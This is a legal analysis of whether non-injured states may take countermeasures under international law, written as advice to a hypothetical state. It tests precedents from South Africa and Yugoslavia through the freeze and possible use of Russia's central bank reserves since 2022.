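T can cite Article 54 to show that the 2001 Articles do not themselves prohibit third-party countermeasures, but not as authority for taking them. If T tells H that it is suspending the air services treaty "under Article 54", H can correctly reply that the article gives no state that power. T should instead cite customary international law as its authority, and use Article 54 only to answer the argument that the Commission reserved countermeasures for injured states.

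Similarly, H can quote the commentary as evidence that the right was not established in 2001, but it cannot treat "no clearly recognized entitlement" as a prohibition or assume that custom has not changed since.

Article 54 sets no conditions for third-party countermeasures. The International Law Commission's draft of 2000 included rules on when a non-injured state needs the injured state's request, how serious the breach must be and how several responding states should coordinate, but the Commission deleted it. The draft does not bind anyone, though following its rules would make a non-injured state's countermeasures easier to defend.

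The Commission based its caution on a short list of cases, the latest from 1998. Dawidowicz argues that the Commission underestimated how much state practice existed, how consistent it was and how many regions it came from. If he is right, T has a better case than the commentary suggests, but it must base that case on state practice.

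## Practice from Uganda to Belarus, 1978 to 2021

Governments often impose sanctions, but most examples would be useless to T's adviser as evidence of custom, because the sanctions broke no duty or had some other legal basis. The adviser therefore has to test each case before relying on it. The Commission's commentary on Article 54 lists only six cases in which states seem to have taken countermeasures without being injured, and two more in which they suspended treaties on a different ground. Later writers have proposed more than thirty cases.

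### Three questions for every case

A case helps T only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Was the acting state non-injured, but with a legal interest in the duty that the target broke?
2. Did its measure break a duty that it owed to the target? If it did not, the measure was retorsion.
3. Does every other justification fail to explain the measure?

The last question eliminates the most cases. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, lists the main alternative explanations. A state may be suspending a treaty because the other party has materially breached it or because circumstances have fundamentally changed. It may be acting in collective self-defence, or refusing to recognise or assist an unlawful situation. It may be using the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods.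 A binding Security Council decision would be another explanation.

States rarely say which of these justifications they rely on, so the adviser must often work it out from the dates and the text of the treaty. Some are available only to a state that claims them. Chatham House points out that a state must specifically invoke the GATT exception, so the exception is a poor explanation for the actions of a government that never mentioned it.

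### South Africa, 1986

In July 1985, after South Africa's government declared a state of emergency, the Security Council recommended boycotts in particular economic sectors and a freeze on cultural and sporting relations. The United States went further in October 1986, when Congress enacted the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned new investment and many imports and ended South African Airways' right to land in the United States.

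Apartheid did not injure the United States under Article 42, because its victims were people under South African rule. But *Barcelona Traction* listed protection from racial discrimination among the obligations owed to all states, so the United States had a legal interest in South Africa's compliance.

The flight ban clearly broke the two countries' 1947 air services agreement, which either side could end only by giving a year's notice. The American government gave notice and then revoked the airline's permit within days. According to Katselli Proukaki, in *The Problem of Enforcement in International Law*, the administration had warned Congress that a flight ban would violate the agreement and might lead to arbitration and damages. The airline sued and lost, but the American court decided only that Congress had meant the ban to take effect at once and could override the agreement in domestic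 law.

The suspension of landing rights can only be justified as a countermeasure. The Security Council had made a recommendation, which does not release states from their treaties, and the recommendation did not include landing rights. South Africa had not broken the air services agreement, and the GATT exception does not cover landing rights. The Act's stated aim also suited a countermeasure, since it was to encourage reforms "leading to the establishment of a non-racial democracy".

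The ban is practice of the relevant kind, but there is a serious objection to treating it as evidence of legal belief, because the administration's warning may show that officials thought they were breaking the law, not exercising a right. In a second example, Australia suspended its air services agreement with South Africa after the Commonwealth called for sanctions, without giving the twelve months' notice that the agreement required.

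African governments had acted much earlier. In 1960 a conference of independent African states in Addis Ababa called on states to embargo trade with South Africa, close their ports to its ships and refuse its aircraft landing and overflight rights. Ghana acted within about a month, and others followed, including Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Uganda, Indonesia, Kuwait and Pakistan. Many of these states belonged to GATT, as did South Africa, but Katselli Proukaki finds that none of them tried to justify its embargo under a GATT exception.

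The Netherlands was more cautious. In 1979 its foreign minister told parliament that Dutch obligations under GATT and two European treaties prevented an oil embargo unless the Security Council made one mandatory. A count of sanctions would miss this kind of evidence because it leaves out governments that decided against sanctions for legal reasons.

### Yugoslavia, 1991 and 1998

European governments twice broke off treaty relations with Yugoslavia without the required notice, but only the second case is much use to T.

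In November 1991, as war spread through Yugoslavia, the European Community suspended its 1983 cooperation agreement with the country, effective immediately. The agreement required either side to give six months' notice before leaving, and the Security Council had imposed an arms embargo but no trade restrictions. The Community justified the suspension legally by arguing that the war had radically changed the circumstances in which it had made the agreement.

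Racke, a German wine importer that had lost lower customs duties, challenged the suspension. The European Court of Justice upheld it in 1998, reasoning that peace in Yugoslavia had been an essential condition of an agreement meant to promote development and welfare. Part of the test for changed circumstances is whether they radically changed a party's obligations, and the legal scholar Christine Chinkin doubts that the fighting did this to the Community's own obligations under the agreement. Katselli Proukaki shares this doubt and suggests that the suspension could therefore qualify as a countermeasure.

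That seems too generous. The Community relied on a different legal ground, and a court accepted it. T can criticise the reasoning, but it cannot easily cite the case as an example of something the Community never claimed to do.

In 1998 the Security Council again imposed only an arms embargo, this time over Yugoslavia's repression in Kosovo, and Russia opposed economic measures. The European Union nevertheless froze Yugoslav government funds and banned flights by Yugoslav airlines.

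The United Kingdom's 1959 air services agreement with Yugoslavia required twelve months' notice, which the government at first intended to give before imposing the flight ban. A newspaper reported that British officials had told other member states in a confidential memo that EU members had no right to take "reprisals", because the abuses in Kosovo did not directly affect them. Greece also delayed its ban because of its agreement with Yugoslavia.

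After fierce criticism from its partners, the British government reversed its position in September and stopped the flights at once. The foreign secretary, Robin Cook, said that President Milošević had forfeited the notice period on "moral and political grounds", but accepted that the agreement still bound the United Kingdom. The Yugoslav government protested that the bans were "unlawful, unilateral and an example of the policy of discrimination".

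The flight bans meet all three conditions. The British government itself had said that the abuses did not directly affect EU members. Its ban broke the 1959 agreement, and an arms embargo did not authorise it. The government gave moral and political grounds, which are not a legal justification. The British case is better evidence of practice than the 1991 suspension, partly because the government offered no legal argument.

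When the Yugoslav airline JAT challenged the ban, the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled in June 1999 that it was a lawful countermeasure. The court found that the ban answered an earlier breach, was proportionate, and followed a demand to stop the breach. Official bodies rarely call a measure a countermeasure so plainly, but this was one national court, and the British government had recently taken the opposite view.

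### The commentary's other cases

The remaining cases in the commentary are set out below, with details from Katselli Proukaki's account where the commentary is brief.

| Case | Measure | Duty broken | Reason given | Target's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1978 | US ban on all imports and on exports of goods and technology | Probably GATT, to which both states belonged | Uganda's government had committed genocide | None in the commentary |
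| Poland, 1981 | US and five European states suspended the landing rights of the airline LOT | Air services agreements; the American one required consultation and a year's notice | Repression under martial law; the US cited "exceedingly serious world events" | LOT protested that the American agreement did not allow immediate suspension |
| Soviet Union, 1981 | US suspended Aeroflot's landing rights | A 1966 air agreement, though the US denied any breach | Soviet responsibility for the repression in Poland | None in the commentary |
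| Argentina, 1982 | European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned imports | GATT; for the Community, also agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb | Invasion of the Falkland Islands; the GATT security exception and "inherent rights" | The Community's measures violated GATT and the UN Charter |
| Iraq, 1990 | US and European Community imposed trade embargoes and asset freezes | Possibly the immunity of state property | Invasion of Kuwait, whose government consented to the measures | None in the commentary |
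| Suriname, 1982 | Netherlands suspended development payments | A treaty that entitled Suriname to the money | Human rights violations had fundamentally changed the circumstances | None in the commentary |

Suriname, like Yugoslavia in 1991, is not an example of a countermeasure, because the Dutch government also relied on changed circumstances. The Aeroflot suspension is a weak example. The American government argued that the last agreement on the number of flights had expired in 1979, so Aeroflot had since been flying only with American permission. If that was right, the suspension was retorsion rather than a countermeasure.

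The action against LOT broke clear treaty commitments, and no exception in the American agreement covered it. It is less clear what Poland had done wrong. The United States cited the UN Charter, without naming a provision, and the Helsinki Final Act, which is not legally binding. Katselli Proukaki argues that arbitrary detention and unfair trials breach basic human rights, which are every state's concern. That is plausible, but other parts of the crackdown, such as the restrictions on trade unions, are harder to treat as breaches of duties owed to all states.

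Genocide plainly breaches a duty owed to all states, but the American trade embargo on Uganda may not have been a countermeasure, because the United States might have defended it as lawful under the GATT security exception. However, the American statute gave genocide as its reason, not a threat to the United States. The embargo probably was a countermeasure, but this is less certain than when a state breaks an air services agreement.

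In the Argentine case, the GATT exception might excuse the import bans, although Spain and Brazil disputed this. It could not excuse the Community's suspension of the agreement on mutton and lamb, which had no basis in GATT. The Community, Australia and Canada also told other GATT members that they were exercising "inherent rights". Dawidowicz takes this to include a customary right to take third-party countermeasures. The scholars Elisabeth Zoller and Pieter Jan Kuyper instead explain the measures as collective self-defence, which the UN Charter calls an inherent right. The states never mentioned self-defence in the GATT debates, but that explanation remains possible because the United Kingdom was under attack and had asked for help.

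The United States acted against Iraq on 2 August and the Security Council ordered sanctions on 6 August, so the case offers at most four days of practice. Collective self-defence is again a possible explanation.

### What Dawidowicz found

Dawidowicz bases his criticism of the Commission on a survey of state practice, which he says has grown since 2001. In his view, governments have repeatedly broken obligations in response to serious wrongs against others, and no legal explanation fits this conduct better than third-party countermeasures. He also finds that they usually acted after many states had condemned the breach, and in several cases while the Security Council was dealing with the matter.

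Some of the additional cases are stronger than those in the commentary. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Canada suspended Soviet fishing rights under a 1976 agreement. The agreement did not provide for suspension, and it allowed either side to leave only after six years, and then on twelve months' notice. Canada acted within three weeks, and Prime Minister Joe Clark supported measures to press the Soviet Union to withdraw. New Zealand suspended a similar agreement. Neither country was injured, and no treaty exception or Security Council decision explains the suspensions.

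The American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is less helpful as a precedent. President Carter admitted that he did not expect his measures to force a withdrawal, and said they would impose consequences on the Soviet Union. That aim is closer to punishing a state than to inducing it to comply.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. Several governments suspended Aeroflot flights for two weeks. Some of those states had lost nationals and could claim to be injured, but Katselli Proukaki counts West Germany among those that had not. The West German government acknowledged that its aviation agreement with the Soviet Union did not provide for the suspension.

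The best case from outside the West is the embargo on Burundi, which several neighbouring states agreed to impose at a summit in Arusha after a military coup in 1996. Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda belonged to the same trade regime as Burundi but did not invoke the regime's security exception. Rwanda and Zaire were also bound by a regional convention that required three years' notice to leave. Burundi protested that the embargo violated the UN Charter and general international law. Botswana told the Security Council that the neighbours deserved praise, although a few years later it criticised third-party countermeasures during the Commission's drafting.

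The declared purpose of the embargo on Burundi was to restore democratic rule. It is far from settled that a coup violates a duty owed to other states, so the embargo may not have been a response to an earlier breach. Burundi's neighbours would have a stronger case if they could show that they were responding to the killings in its civil war.

Longer lists can also mislead. Katselli Proukaki includes the asset freezes against Nigeria that governments agreed on in 1995, which had no effect because the money had already moved to Swiss banks. She also includes the *Soering* case, in which the European Court of Human Rights barred the United Kingdom from extraditing a murder suspect to the United States while he risked prolonged detention on death row. This was not a countermeasure, because the British government was not trying to make the United States end a breach. Such cases may show that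 governments take human rights seriously, but T would weaken its argument by citing them.

### Asset freezes from Zimbabwe to Belarus

Since 2000, governments have often responded to repression by freezing assets, which stops the owner from moving or using them but does not transfer ownership. Writers who support third-party countermeasures generally treat freezing a state's assets as a breach of international law. The body of practice is large if they are right, but if such freezes are lawful, most of the recent cases are retorsion.

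Immunity generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure by courts, but Chatham House reports that some governments believe it does not cover orders by ministers or parliaments. On that view, a government that freezes a foreign central bank's reserves by decree breaks no duty. The view is contested, and no international court has settled the question.

It also matters whose money is frozen. The European Union's 2000 regulation on Myanmar froze the funds of certain people connected with important government functions. A general's private savings are not state property in the way a central bank's reserves are, so it is harder to identify a duty that the Union broke towards Myanmar. The same difficulty arises with many freezes on individual officials elsewhere.

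**Zimbabwe.** From 2002 the European Union responded to political violence under Robert Mugabe with travel bans, an arms embargo and asset freezes, and it suspended development aid. The travel bans and the arms embargo were retorsion. The aid treaty expressly allowed appropriate measures in response to human rights violations, so suspending aid did not break it. Only the asset freezes could count as countermeasures, and whether they do depends on the dispute about immunity and on whose assets they covered.

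**Myanmar.** The United States, Switzerland and EU members froze assets and restricted trade and investment. Myanmar belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers GATT, so the trade restrictions may have broken a duty. But the security exception is available for trade in goods, and T would have to check whether each government had invoked it.

**Libya.** During the repression of 2011, the United States and Switzerland froze assets and restricted trade, and the Arab League suspended Libya. Libya was not a WTO member, so the trade restrictions broke no duty unless a separate agreement protected the trade. The Security Council soon ordered asset freezes, so the national measures needed another justification only for the short period before then.

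The evidence is strongest for Syria, because governments froze its central bank's assets without an order from the Security Council. EU members, the United States, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Turkey and Japan all took part in sanctions. A coalition called the Friends of the Syrian People set up a working group on sanctions, and in September 2012 its sixty members welcomed the pressure on the government and called on other states to follow. Dawidowicz takes this as a sign that a very large number of states were willing to adopt measures that would ordinarily be unlawful.

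That conclusion is slightly overstated. Welcoming another government's freeze differs from imposing one, and a member that already thought freezes were lawful had no reason to consider countermeasures. The trade bans on Syria, like those on Libya, were mostly retorsion because Syria was outside the WTO.

**Belarus.** The United States froze assets in 2006 over political repression. In May 2021 Belarus diverted an airliner flying from Greece to Lithuania and arrested a journalist on board, and the European Union closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines. Chatham House lists this ban as possible evidence of third-party countermeasures. The ban would have broken any air services agreement that gave those airlines landing rights in a member state. But Lithuania and Greece had grievances of their own, so T would need to find an uninjured member state with such an agreement. T would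 also have to show that the rule against diverting the aircraft protected a common interest of all parties to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The later sanctions over Belarus's support for the invasion of Ukraine belong with the measures against Russia.

### Practice by African and Arab states

Critics have long objected that most of the practice comes from the United States, European countries and their allies. This matters even if every Western case is sound, because customary international law requires representative practice. The early embargoes on South Africa and the action against Burundi partly counter this objection. Dawidowicz also identifies third-party countermeasures by Tanzania against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe.

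The Arab examples are more doubtful. Dawidowicz considers Syria's suspension from the Arab League unlawful on its face, so it would need a justification. But the League acted as an organisation, and Article 54 does not cover acts of organisations. T could cite the suspension as a sign of regional support, but it is weak evidence that Arab states claim a right to break their own treaties.

In 2017 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates imposed a land, sea and air blockade on Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism in breach of the Riyadh Agreements. As parties to those agreements, they could claim that Qatar had injured them directly. Countermeasures by an injured state, however severe, are not evidence that non-injured states may also take them.

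A separate weakness is that states have acted selectively. Katselli Proukaki points out that the United States, which punished the Soviet Union over Afghanistan, kept giving Turkey aid after it occupied part of Cyprus in 1974. She argues that inaction does not count against the right, since governments often hold back for economic reasons. No state has to use a right, but if governments act mainly against their rivals, it becomes harder to tell whether they are following a legal rule or a foreign policy.

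### Which cases survive

The strongest examples of countermeasures by non-injured states are the American and Australian suspensions of South African landing rights, the European flight bans against Yugoslavia in 1998, and the Canadian and New Zealand suspensions of Soviet fishing rights. West Germany's suspension of Aeroflot flights in 1983 is nearly as strong. The measures against LOT and the embargo on Burundi also count if the target had broken a duty owed to the acting states. The embargoes on South Africa in the 1960s and on Uganda in 1978 count if GATT's exceptions do not justify them, and the suspension of the mutton and lamb agreement counts if collective self-defence does not justify it. The freeze on the Syrian central bank's assets counts if immunity protects state property from government orders.

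State practice is more extensive than the Commission acknowledged, but much less extensive than the longest lists suggest. The secure cases involve agreements that a government can easily be shown to have broken, which has little to do with how grave the original wrong was. Air services and fishing agreements, for instance, usually state how much notice a party must give. T's plan to suspend H's landing rights is therefore the kind of measure with the best precedents.

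The precedents for countermeasures against a state that hosts a dangerous AI system are much weaker. In the well-established cases, states were responding to apartheid, invasion or violent repression by the target government, not to a failure to control a private laboratory. The closest parallel is the Tehran hostage crisis, in which Iran failed to protect the American embassy from militants who seized it in November 1979. After the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions in the Security Council, the foreign ministers of the European Community decided in May 1980 to apply them anyway, including by suspending contracts made since the seizure. Katselli Proukaki counts this as a third-party countermeasure, but she notes that Dawidowicz does not. The British orders that followed applied only to new contracts, and refusing new business breaches no duty unless a treaty guarantees that business.

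## Measures against Russia since 2022

The response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine involves more states and far more money than any earlier case. Hardly any government outside Russia's closest allies denies that Russia broke a duty owed to every state. It is less clear which responses broke a duty owed to Russia, and whether the governments that took those measures thought the law of countermeasures allowed them to do so.

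### The breach and the 141 votes

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a draft Security Council resolution the next day. The General Assembly met in emergency session and on 2 March adopted resolution ES-11/1 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The resolution deplored Russia's "aggression" as a violation of the UN Charter and demanded that it withdraw. Aggression was the first example in *Barcelona Traction* of a breach that concerns all states, so the first two questions, which duty Russia had breached and to whom it owed that duty, were easy to answer.

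The resolution did not recommend sanctions, so each government that broke an agreement with Russia needed its own justification. Only around forty governments imposed substantial sanctions, mostly in Europe and North America, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia and a few others. Roughly a hundred states, including Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, voted to condemn the invasion but did not join the sanctions. Their votes are good evidence of the breach, but a state can agree that Russia committed aggression without accepting that uninjured states may suspend their treaties with it.

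### Crimea, 2014

The measures that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 add little evidence about countermeasures by non-injured states. The European Union, the United States and others banned named people from travelling, froze the assets of individuals and companies, and restricted lending to Russian banks and sales of oil equipment. Much of this was retorsion. Where the restrictions might have broken a treaty, the EU could rely on an exception in that treaty. The Russian oil company Rosneft argued that they violated the partnership agreement between the EU and Russia. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2017 because the agreement allowed measures to protect essential security in times of war or serious international tension, so the court did not need to consider whether the restrictions were justified as countermeasures.

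### Closed airspace

On 28 February 2022 the EU closed its airspace and airports to Russian airlines, to aircraft registered in Russia and to other aircraft that Russians own, charter or control. The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States imposed similar bans within days of one another.

The Chicago Convention leaves each state in control of its own airspace. Under Article 6, scheduled airlines need permission to fly in or over another country, which they usually get through an air services agreement between the two governments. Private and charter flights have a limited right of entry under Article 5. The bans therefore affected rights under both the Convention and air services agreements.

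The Convention has two exceptions for emergencies. Article 9 lets a state close its airspace immediately, but only if it treats the aircraft of all other countries alike, so it cannot justify a ban on Russian aircraft alone. Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states "affected" by a war, whether as belligerents or neutrals, and of any state that declares a national emergency and notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization. Poland could plausibly claim to be affected by the war in Ukraine, though Canada would find that harder.

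But Article 89 excuses only breaches of the Chicago Convention. A government that stopped Aeroflot's scheduled flights without the notice required by its agreement with Russia would still need another justification. Some agreements let a government suspend permits on safety or other grounds, so the adviser has to read each one. Where an agreement has no such clause, the closures resemble the suspensions of South African and Yugoslav landing rights, though many more governments acted at once.

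### Trade preferences

WTO members must normally charge each other's goods the lowest tariff they charge any country's. Canada withdrew this treatment from Russia on 3 March 2022 and imposed a 35 per cent tariff on most Russian goods. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan also withdrew it, while the EU relied mainly on import bans.

These measures plainly departed from the basic rule of GATT, but the governments justified them on grounds other than countermeasures. In a joint statement to the WTO in March 2022, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and others used the language of the GATT security exception, saying that they would take actions they considered necessary to protect their essential security interests.

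Russia had invoked the exception itself when Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods in transit, and a WTO panel accepted the defence in 2019. The panel held that it could check whether a war or other emergency existed, and that a state must explain which essential interests it is protecting. A country far from the war might have some difficulty meeting the second requirement. Even so, the tariffs are poor evidence of a right to take third-party countermeasures, because the governments said they were relying on the exception.

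### The central bank's reserves

Many countries keep part of their central bank's reserves abroad, as deposits or government bonds. By 26 February 2022 the European Commission, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Italy had announced, without warning Russia first, that they would block those of Russia's central bank. In *Legal*, an article on whether the freeze was lawful, Moiseienko (2023) considers the lack of warning justified because Russia could have used the time to move the money.

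Published estimates of the sum differ widely. Moiseienko gives about $350 billion, from a White House briefing on 27 February 2022. Buatte (2026), in *From Deep Freeze to Seize*, gives $280 billion. The White House figure was published before most custodians had reported what they held, and was probably estimated from Russia's own published breakdown of its reserves. Later totals rely more on disclosures by custodians and governments, which are still incomplete. For Luxembourg alone, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found estimates from several billion euros to around €20 billion. Totals also change with exchange rates, because most of the assets are in Europe and many totals are in euros, and with interest rates, which affect the market value of bonds.

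The largest share is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. It had about €185 billion of Russian assets in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). That makes Belgium much more exposed to Russian claims than any other country.

The freeze is the most important measure for T's adviser. Whether it broke a duty owed to Russia depends on immunity. If it did, it is by far the largest third-party countermeasure on record, and if not, it was a very large act of retorsion.

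### Does immunity protect assets from a government order?

State immunity, which protects a state's property from foreign courts, is especially strong for central banks. But ministers and EU institutions, not courts, ordered the freeze of Russia's reserves.

The texts mention only courts. The 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity, which is not yet in force, protects a state and its property from "the jurisdiction of the courts of another State". Its rules on attachment and seizure also concern court proceedings. The older European convention has only eight parties and, as Moiseienko reads it, the same limit. There are three ways to apply these rules to a government order:

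- The order could count as a judicial act in disguise, since the 2004 convention defines a court by its function. Moiseienko rejects this. Governments and the Security Council freeze assets regularly as foreign policy, and nobody treats them as courts when they do.
- Customary law could be wider than the written conventions, so that immunity covers orders by ministers too.
- Immunity could simply not apply to ministers' orders.

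The choice is between the last two views. Jean-Marc Thouvenin and Victor Grandaubert take the wider one, which has a strong argument from principle. A freeze blocks the money equally whether a minister or a judge orders it, and the minister's order probably comes with fewer safeguards. If immunity exists to avoid friction between states, it makes little sense to forbid the more careful procedure and allow the less careful one.

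On the narrow view, the purpose of immunity is to protect a state from the indignity of being judged by another country's courts. This view treats protection against all interference as a separate idea, called inviolability, which the law gives to embassies but not to state property in general. Australia made this argument at the International Court of Justice after its officials seized documents belonging to East Timor, but the case ended without a ruling.

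Practice slightly favours the narrow view. The United States has frozen property of Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela by executive order, and the targets raised immunity less often than one might expect. Iran sued over immunity, but the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction over that part of the case. Moiseienko finds no uninvolved state that objected on grounds of immunity. Russia called the freeze of its reserves "highway robbery", but seems to have taken about half a year to expressly invoke immunity.

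Moiseienko thinks the narrow view is better, but adds that "it would take a brave legal counsel" to rely on it alone, which seems fair. This is awkward for T's adviser, because a stronger argument that the freeze was lawful anyway makes the freeze weaker evidence about countermeasures.

Moiseienko nevertheless considers it "virtually certain" that the freeze is lawful, since it would be a justified countermeasure even if immunity applied. Moiseienko reasons that a duty owed to all states lets all states invoke responsibility, "which includes the imposition of countermeasures". But Article 54 left open whether non-injured states may take countermeasures. The conclusion is convincing for a reader who already accepts third-party countermeasures, and Moiseienko acknowledges that someone who rejects them altogether could reach a different one.

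### What governments and courts gave as reasons

The EU studied the doctrine after it had already acted. In June 2022, more than three months after the freeze, a paper from the French presidency set off a broad debate among the legal experts who advise the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers make decisions. The experts asked the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) to clarify how the concept had developed. The EEAS presented a first research paper at an informal meeting in Prague on 15 July. Its revised version, *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), took account of comments from member states.

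The sequence shows that European governments considered the doctrine relevant to their actions, but not that belief in it led them to act in February. An internal research paper marked for limited circulation is also weaker evidence of *opinio juris* than a legal claim a government makes openly to the state it is acting against.

In July 2022, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by RT France, the French channel of the Russian state broadcaster RT, to the Union's ban on its broadcasts. The court treated the ban as part of the Union's peaceful response to Russian aggression, which it described as a violation of obligations erga omnes. T can quote this to show that a court linked measures by non-injured states to a breach that concerns all states. But the judgment is modest support at best for countermeasures by non-injured states, because the court did not have to decide whether they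 were available. The main issues were the Council's powers and freedom of expression, and it is hard to identify a duty owed to Russia that a ban on a French company's broadcasts would have broken.

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), whose members coordinated the freeze, have repeatedly declared that Russia's assets will stay blocked until Russia ends its aggression and pays for the damage, and that any action will comply with international law. The conditions for unblocking the assets match the aims of a countermeasure, but the leaders have not named countermeasures as their legal basis in these statements. The United States has separately claimed that it is itself injured, which would make the third-party doctrine unnecessary.

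Moiseienko's explanation is that governments dislike admitting that their conduct would be illegal if another state had not broken the law first. That is probably true, but it cannot replace the legal claim that governments have not made. A government may also keep quiet because it is unsure, or because its lawyers and its allies disagree.

### Should the money go to Ukraine?

Confiscation would go further than a freeze by taking the assets and spending them on Ukraine, whose losses had already reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 2022. Canada in 2022 and the United States in 2024 passed laws allowing their governments to confiscate Russian state property, but authority under domestic law does not remove the objection under international law.

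The Dutch international lawyer Menno Kamminga has defended confiscation as a permissible third-party countermeasure. Buatte also argues that countermeasures are the best legal basis for confiscation by the G7 countries, but examines the rule against unlawful expropriation, an obstacle often overlooked in the debate over immunity. A state that is free to freeze assets by executive order may still break that rule if it takes them without compensation.

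Supporters can point out that Article 49 requires a measure to be reversible only "as far as possible", and that money is easy to return or to set off against a debt. They can also argue that, because Russia owes Ukraine reparation, it loses nothing it was entitled to keep if governments pass on its reserves to Ukraine and reduce its debt by the same amount.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Article 49, which limits countermeasures to the non-performance of obligations "for the time being". A government that has spent another state's reserves has done more than pause an obligation. Confiscation also removes an incentive for Russia to comply, because it could no longer recover the money by doing so. The set-off argument works only if someone has fixed the amount of the debt, and here the governments holding the assets would both fix it and collect it. Many European governments have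 signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine, which may eventually determine the amount independently.

The American scholar Ingrid Brunk agrees that an executive freeze does not violate immunity, but she is among the critics of confiscation as a countermeasure. She has also questioned whether the duty to pay reparation for aggression is owed to all states, as the ban on aggression is. If it is not, and Russia withdrew its troops but refused to pay, only Ukraine might have the right to take countermeasures, and other states would have to release the frozen assets.

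Moiseienko answers that reparation for a grave breach of the UN Charter concerns international peace and therefore everyone. Articles 48 and 54, which both mention reparation, support this answer, as does the International Court of Justice's 2026 judgment for The Gambia. But Brunk's doubt has some basis, since 94 states voted for the General Assembly's November 2022 resolution that Russia must make reparation, compared with the 141 that had condemned the invasion.

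### Profits as a middle course

The EU found a way to send money to Ukraine without settling these questions. When a Russian-owned bond at Euroclear matures, the issuer repays it in cash, and the sanctions prevent Euroclear from passing the cash on. Euroclear invests the cash and earns interest, and its terms do not require it to pay that interest to the Russian central bank.

In 2024 the Council of the EU required companies like Euroclear to set these extraordinary profits aside and then to hand over nearly all of them for Ukraine. In the recitals, which give the reasons for a law, the Council said that the profits were not sovereign assets, so the rules protecting such assets did not apply. In October 2024 the G7 finalised loans to Ukraine of about $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits. Москва 24's *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026), a report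 of 30 October 2026, put the profits at €3.6 billion, 6 per cent less than a year earlier.

If the Council's reasoning is right, taking the profits breaks no duty to Russia and does not need to be justified as a countermeasure. But the profits exist only because of the freeze, which weakens the argument. If a tribunal found the freeze unlawful, Russia could claim its lost income as part of full reparation, regardless of who owned the interest under Euroclear's contracts.

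### The loan that leaders did not approve

In autumn 2025 the European Commission proposed to use the cash itself. Euroclear would lend it to the Union, which would lend about €140 billion to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. The Russian central bank would keep its claim against Euroclear, and guarantees would cover Euroclear if it had to pay the bank.

The Commission maintained that using Russian assets for a loan to Ukraine was not confiscation, and a legal analysis from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2025) supports this view. Opponents warned that Russia or its central bank would sue for expropriation. The European Policy Centre's *Using Russian assets for a loan to Ukraine is legal* explicitly defends the loan as a third-party countermeasure. It argues that the plan is reversible because Russia keeps its claim and regains access to the assets once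 it stops fighting and pays.

This argument is better than the one for outright confiscation, but it depends on the guarantees. If Russia never pays, the Union can honour Russia's claim only with somebody else's money. If the Union never intends to honour the claim, the arrangement differs from confiscation mostly in form. Montoya (2026), writing for the Jacques Delors Institute, preferred a jointly funded loan, partly because an organisation that advocates a rules-based world should keep to its own standards.

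The plan also faced political difficulties. In October 2025 EU leaders declined to endorse it, and The Star's *EU pledges financial aid to Ukraine but demurs on Russian assets plan* (2025) reports that the latest draft of their conclusions dropped a sentence asking for proposals to use the cash. At a summit in December, 25 of the 27 leaders supported a text (European Council, 2025) that provided Ukraine with a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027, funded by ordinary EU borrowing. Ukraine repays the loan only when it receives reparations. Until then the assets stay blocked, and the Union "reserves its right" to use them for repayment, in accordance with EU and international law. The leaders also asked for technical and legal work on the original plan to continue.

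### The transfer ban of December 2025

A few days before that summit, the Union had changed the legal basis for the freeze. Until then, the member states had to renew it unanimously every six months, so one government could have released the money. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025), adopted on 12 December 2025, prohibits any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets for as long as certain conditions last. It is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Council to deal with serious economic difficulties by qualified majority. This avoids the six-monthly vote, as the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) explains.

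The regulation presents the ban as economic protection. The Council argued that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, and that both would harm the Union's economy. The European Commission had described the ban as a complement to the sanctions, with different aims. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the ban is still mainly foreign policy, which normally requires unanimity under the EU treaties.

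That dispute is about EU law and does not involve T. The regulation matters to T because it never mentions countermeasures. It calls the ban "temporary, reversible and under periodic review", much as a lawyer would describe a countermeasure, and it calls the war a blatant violation of Ukraine's sovereignty. But even though this was the clearest occasion in years to do so, it does not claim that Russia's breach of a duty owed to all states entitles the Union to withhold something owed to Russia. It makes a different claim.

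The conditions for ending the ban do not quite fit the doctrine of countermeasures either. Russia must end the war and provide enough reparation to rebuild Ukraine without adverse consequences for the EU. Its actions must also no longer pose a serious risk to the EU economy. Under the doctrine, countermeasures would have to end once Russia stopped fighting and made full reparation, even if that economic risk remained.

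The Council also recorded extensive harm to the member states themselves. It cited recent airspace violations in nine of them, 4.3 million people under temporary protection, and possible costs of more than €155 billion for hosting refugees. A violation of Polish or Estonian airspace breaches a duty owed to that country individually. Some of the states behind the ban may therefore be injured states, at least for part of Russia's conduct, and their participation is less useful as a precedent for T.

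### Russian countermoves and the court cases

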